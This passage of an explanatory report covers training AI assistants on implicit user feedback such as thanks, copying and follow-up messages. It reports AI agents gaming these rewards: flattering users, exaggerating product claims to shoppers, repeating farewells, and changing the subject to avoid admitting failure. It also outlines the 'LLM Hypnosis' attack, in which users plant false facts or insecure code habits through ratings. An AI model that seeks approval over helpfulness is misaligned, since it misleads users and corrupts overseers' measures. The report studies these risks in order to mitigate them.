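The reward model treats each copied reply as liked and each uncopied one as partly liked, in proportion to the chance that the user liked it. Both models then update their estimates, and the cycle repeats.

In the earlier example, users liked 80 of the agent's 100 factual answers and 80 of its 100 chatty replies, but copied 48 of the factual answers and only 4 of the chatty replies. With $p = 0.8$ and $t = 0.6$, each uncopied factual answer counts as 62% liked. With $t = 0.05$, each uncopied chatty reply counts as 79% liked. Adding these to the copied ones gives the correct total of 80 likes for each kind.

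The example works because it starts with the right values of $p$ and $t$. Wang and colleagues prove that their method is unbiased, meaning that on average it gives the same training signal as users' true preferences would. But the proof assumes the estimated chances of belonging to each group are correct, and a developer can work out only $p \times t$ from a log of copies. If users copy 4% of chatty replies, they may like 80% and copy 5% of those, or like 5% and copy 80% of those. The formulas are symmetric in $p$ and $t$, so they can't distinguish these explanations. The developer could find out which is right by asking some users whether they liked replies they hadn't copied.

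The researchers tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets of rated replies. They simulated which positive ratings would show up as a cue and hid the rest. The table shows how well each method recovered the true ratings. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting every missing cue as a dislike | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
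| Best earlier method | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Correcting for missing cues helped a lot, but ImplicitRM was only slightly better than the best earlier method. The correction matters most when cues are rare. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's lead over the crude method was about 0.65 when 10% of likes produced a cue and 0.10 when 90% did.

ImplicitRM also assumes that every cue is a sincere sign of approval. That is reasonable for copying but doubtful for thanks, since some people thank an agent out of habit. The experiments didn't use copying or thanks from real users, so they don't show how well the method would handle either.

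### Adjusting for each user

To subtract each user's average score, Hao and colleagues keep a running average $b$, which they update after each score $r$:

$$b \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,b + \alpha r$$

The number $\alpha$ sets how fast the average changes, and the assistant learns from $r - b$. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1 and a user gives thanks worth 1 point after every reply. After ten replies the average is 0.65, so the next thanks count for 0.35. Thanks from someone whose average is near zero still count for almost a full point. A running average can also adapt to a user who gradually stops saying thanks, as Cobot's users did, but it will also adapt if the assistant gradually gets worse.

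Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, used more of each user's history. They collected 90 people's ratings of 6,474 replies in Chinese conversations about recipes, gifts, travel and learning a skill. A language model read each person's ratings on three of these topics and wrote notes on what separated that person's 3s from 4s and 4s from 5s. It then used the notes to predict the person's ratings on the fourth topic.

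Without notes, the model missed almost all the replies that users disliked. In a test on 20 of the users, it scored 0.05 out of 1 for finding these replies, on a measure that combines precision and recall. The notes raised the score to 0.35, and adjusting the predictions to match the spread of each person's past ratings raised it further to 0.41.

Across all 90 users, the adjusted predictions correlated at 0.36 with the real ratings, compared with 0.21 for the best model that had no information about the user. Reusing the person's ratings of similar earlier replies gave 0.33, so much of the benefit probably came from knowing how generously each person rated. A correlation of 0.36 accounts for only about 13% of the variation in ratings, too little to trust a prediction about a single reply.

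The adjustment also has a drawback. It ranks the new replies and assigns high and low scores in the same proportions as before, so a user would seem as satisfied as ever even if every reply got worse. To compare different chatbots, Wang, Guo and colleagues used another version that keeps such differences visible.

### When a message is unclear

Lin, Neville and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable User Satisfaction Estimation for Conversational Systems with Large Language Models*, had a language model write its own guide to users' reactions. Their method, SPUR, has three steps:

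1. The model reads conversations already labelled as satisfying or unsatisfying and picks out what the user wrote that showed it.
2. It condenses these observations into a list of signs of satisfaction and a list of signs of dissatisfaction.
3. It scores new conversations against the two lists.

In *Learning from interaction with Microsoft Copilot (web)*, Microsoft tested how well SPUR could predict whether users had rated a conversation thumbs-up or thumbs-down. SPUR scored 77.4 out of 100, GPT-4 without the lists scored 74.1, and an open-source reward model of the kind developers train on human judgments scored 17.8. The lists added only about three points, but they also let a developer see why a conversation got its score. The test covered only users who chose to rate their conversations, and their messages may be easier to interpret than most.

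SPUR labels every conversation as satisfied or dissatisfied, even if the user gave no clear sign. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (2025) added a neutral label for scores close to zero. *BoRP* (2026) uses a five-point guide, in which strong praise scores 5, a follow-up that builds on the answer scores 4, and a message with no clear view or a jump to an unrelated topic scores 3. Microsoft found that Copilot's users often changed the subject after a mistake, so scoring topic changes as neutral will hide some dissatisfaction.

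A middle score can still act as a reward. If an agent can't do a task, training would favour changing the subject, because a vague reaction scored 3 is better than the complaint the agent might get for admitting failure. Leaving unclear messages out of training avoids scoring them, but agents can exploit this too, as Cursor's agent did with invalid commands. Excluding unclear messages also makes selection bias worse. Most of the follow-up messages Peng and colleagues sampled were neutral, so a model trained on the rest would learn from the most outspoken users.

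Some messages are clear but apply only to the person who wrote them. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* used a model to check for this. A human reviewed 165 of the model's decisions, found 86.1% right and 7.3% wrong, and didn't know enough to judge the rest. A developer could save complaints that apply to only one person as notes about that user, such as a preference for vegan recipes.

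The check doesn't establish whether a complaint is true. A user's false claim that every tenant must give sixty days' notice could pass because it is about tenants in general. Developers need other checks for mistaken complaints, such as WildReward's correction for complaints about justified refusals.

### Limiting the influence of approval

Even accurate cues can cause side effects if training pushes too hard for them. Han and colleagues used a KL penalty and gave hearts a small weight, yet goodbyes still became more common. They saw the chatbot repeat its farewells only at the higher weight, and concluded that trying several weights was a practical way to limit the problem, though this depends on someone noticing it.

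Reward models often give long replies higher scores, so the team also made sure in advance that length had little effect on their model's scores. Average reply length changed by no more than 2%. Developers can take this precaution only against shortcuts they already know about.

For goodbyes, Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only when a separate helpfulness score is high, though they did not test the idea. The table shows how this rule might work for the tenant, using invented scores and a threshold of 0.8.

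| Reply | Helpfulness | Predicted approval | Simple sum | Approval counted only above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks what the lease says | 0.90 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Warmly says "thirty days" | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.40 | 0.50 |
| Warmly asks what the lease says | 0.85 | 0.50 | 1.35 | 1.35 |

The wrong answer scores higher under the simple sum, but the warm question scores higher when the condition applies. Approval can still influence the agent's tone, but it can't make up for a poor answer.

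This depends on the helpfulness score being right. If the model that scores helpfulness also rates thirty days as correct and gives that reply 0.85, the reply's total rises to 1.75, which is again the highest. The condition also doesn't protect helpfulness above the threshold, so training could replace a reply that scores 0.95 with a more flattering one that scores 0.81. Williams and colleagues found a related weakness when they used a judge to veto harmful conversations, because their chatbot learned from the borderline cases that got through.

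### Waiting for the outcome

A rating given at the end of a conversation depends on what the user expects to happen next, and the agent can influence that expectation. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried collecting ratings after the user had seen the result. Their chatbot advised shoppers choosing between three products. Each shopper needed a particular feature, such as 8K resolution on a television, but had to ask the chatbot which products had it.

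The team trained one version of the chatbot on ratings that a simulated shopper gave straight after the conversation. They trained the other on ratings the shopper gave after making a decision and learning whether the product had the feature. The chatbot's claims could not change what the shopper found out, so exaggerating no longer raised its ratings.

The researchers also scored how well each shopper did. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product without the feature scored −1. Otherwise, the score was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price the shopper paid. Someone who paid $500 when the cheapest suitable television cost $400 would score 0.8. During training on immediate ratings, the simulated shoppers became more satisfied while their average score fell below zero.

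The team then recruited 200 people to try the two versions. Each person gave one rating after deciding whether to buy and a second after the buyers had learned whether their product had the feature.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating before the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
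| Average shopping score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

An ordinary satisfaction survey would have shown almost no difference between the two versions. People who gave higher immediate ratings to the version trained on later ratings tended to have better results, but there was no significant link for the other version.

The participants were following instructions about what to buy, so a bad choice did them little harm. The simulation was also easy to get right because a table listed every product's features. To simulate what happens to the tenant, a model would need the terms of the lease.

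Real outcomes are slower to collect and easy to misread. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial with 2,302 people in the UK. After a 20-minute discussion with GPT-4o about a personal matter, 75% reported following its advice, but their well-being didn't improve. People don't accept all advice, and *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which they seldom adopted moral advice that came with poor reasons. But a developer who rewarded an agent whenever users followed its advice might only make it more persuasive.

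Returning to an agent doesn't prove that the user benefited either. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI and found that those who used chatbots more intensively at the start were more likely to still be using them later. Sustained companionship also predicted lower well-being. The study was observational, so it doesn't prove that the chatbots caused the lower well-being, but it is a good reason not to count every return visit as a success.

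Asking users again works better with a comparison group. *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?* (2026) tested one session with a chatbot and measured people's distress a week and a month later. Among the 173 people who answered after a month, distress had fallen by 9.8 points in the chatbot group and 7.3 points in the control group. The chatbot did help, though its advantage was smaller than after a week. Without the control group, a developer would have credited the chatbot with the full 9.8-point drop, which is nearly four times the 2.5-point difference between the groups.

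Later surveys bring back selection bias, because many people won't answer. Han and colleagues also warn that long-term signals such as retention are much harder to predict from a reply. It may be more practical to use later outcomes to check the earlier cues. For example, a developer could ask a few hundred users a month later whether the advice had worked, then stop rewarding thanks on topics where users had often given thanks for advice that didn't work.

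### Users who plant false answers

Some users may give misleading feedback on purpose. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, showed that someone with an ordinary account could plant false information in a model using only requests and ratings. They got the model to produce a false claim some of the time and rated those replies positively. When the developer trains on the ratings, the model learns to repeat the claim to other people.

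In the main experiments, 200 of the 2,000 training examples were malicious. On questions with two possible answers, the share of false answers about an imaginary animal rose from 5% to 65%. For false financial news, it rose from 34% to 81%. The model also used an insecure programming habit in 60% of its answers to open-ended coding requests. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, so routine testing could miss the problem.

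False facts were much harder to plant in open-ended answers. At the usual scale, the model went back to what it had originally learned. Even when 5,000 of 10,000 examples were malicious, the false claim appeared in only 16% of answers. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to strengthen a habit the model already has, such as writing insecure code, than to replace a fact it has learned. Their main tests used models with seven billion parameters, and commercial services may have protections that these models lacked.

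The number of malicious ratings mattered more than their share of the total. With 100 malicious examples among 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time. A large service therefore can't rely on honest ratings to outweigh an attacker's. It could limit each account to, say, five ratings on a topic. An attacker would then need 20 accounts to supply 100 ratings, which is harder but far from impossible. The same attack might work through typed thanks if a developer rewarded those.

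### Consent and privacy

Unlike people who click a thumbs-up, people who type "thanks" may not know they are giving feedback. Microsoft says it removed personal information from the Copilot conversations, excluded business customers, restricted access to approved researchers and had an ethics board review the work. Wang, Guo and colleagues paid their participants and told them how the conversations might be used. But some safeguards need more personal data. A per-user average requires a record linking each person's conversations, and a follow-up survey requires a way to contact people. Developers should ask permission for both, though the people who agree may not be typical.

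### Reward, correction or monitor?

Developers can also choose how much influence to give a cue. They can use it as a reward, to correct replies, or only to find failures for people to examine.

| Use | What happens after "Thanks!" | What happens after "No, my lease says sixty" |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Training makes the reply more likely | Training makes the reply less likely |
| Source of corrections | Nothing | A model works out a better reply to learn from |
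| Monitor | The count of satisfied users goes up | A person may read the conversation |

Using cues as a reward makes the fullest use of the data. It can even teach an agent preferences that users couldn't put into words, such as tone. But the agent can also learn to elicit thanks or satisfaction without helping the user, and then the developer can no longer use the cue as a good reward or a measure of helpfulness.

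Using cues as corrections gives the agent less reason to seek thanks. It also uses the details of a complaint, which helped most in the experiments with planted errors. But the developer loses almost all the information that thanks and silence might provide, and learns only about failures that users noticed and described. It is also hard to tell whether the corrections worked, since automated judges often rate the uncorrected reply higher.

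Monitoring puts the least pressure on the agent. *Speaking the Right Language* (2025) uses SPUR this way to study how a mismatch in expertise between users and an agent affects satisfaction. But people need time to review the messages. If 17% of follow-up messages are negative, as in Peng and colleagues' sample, a service with a million follow-ups a day would flag 170,000 of them. A team that read 500 of those would see about 0.3%, so it would have to focus on sudden changes and on topics where mistakes do the most harm.

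Even if a company only monitors user approval and never trains on it, releasing only the versions that users approve of most still selects for approval. OpenAI's A/B test shows how that can favour flattery. Han and colleagues recommend using predicted hearts to block a release only if helpfulness, accuracy and safety are also checked separately.

None of the three uses would reveal from "Thanks!" alone that the tenant's notice period was wrong. To find such mistakes, someone has to check a random sample of the conversations that ended happily.
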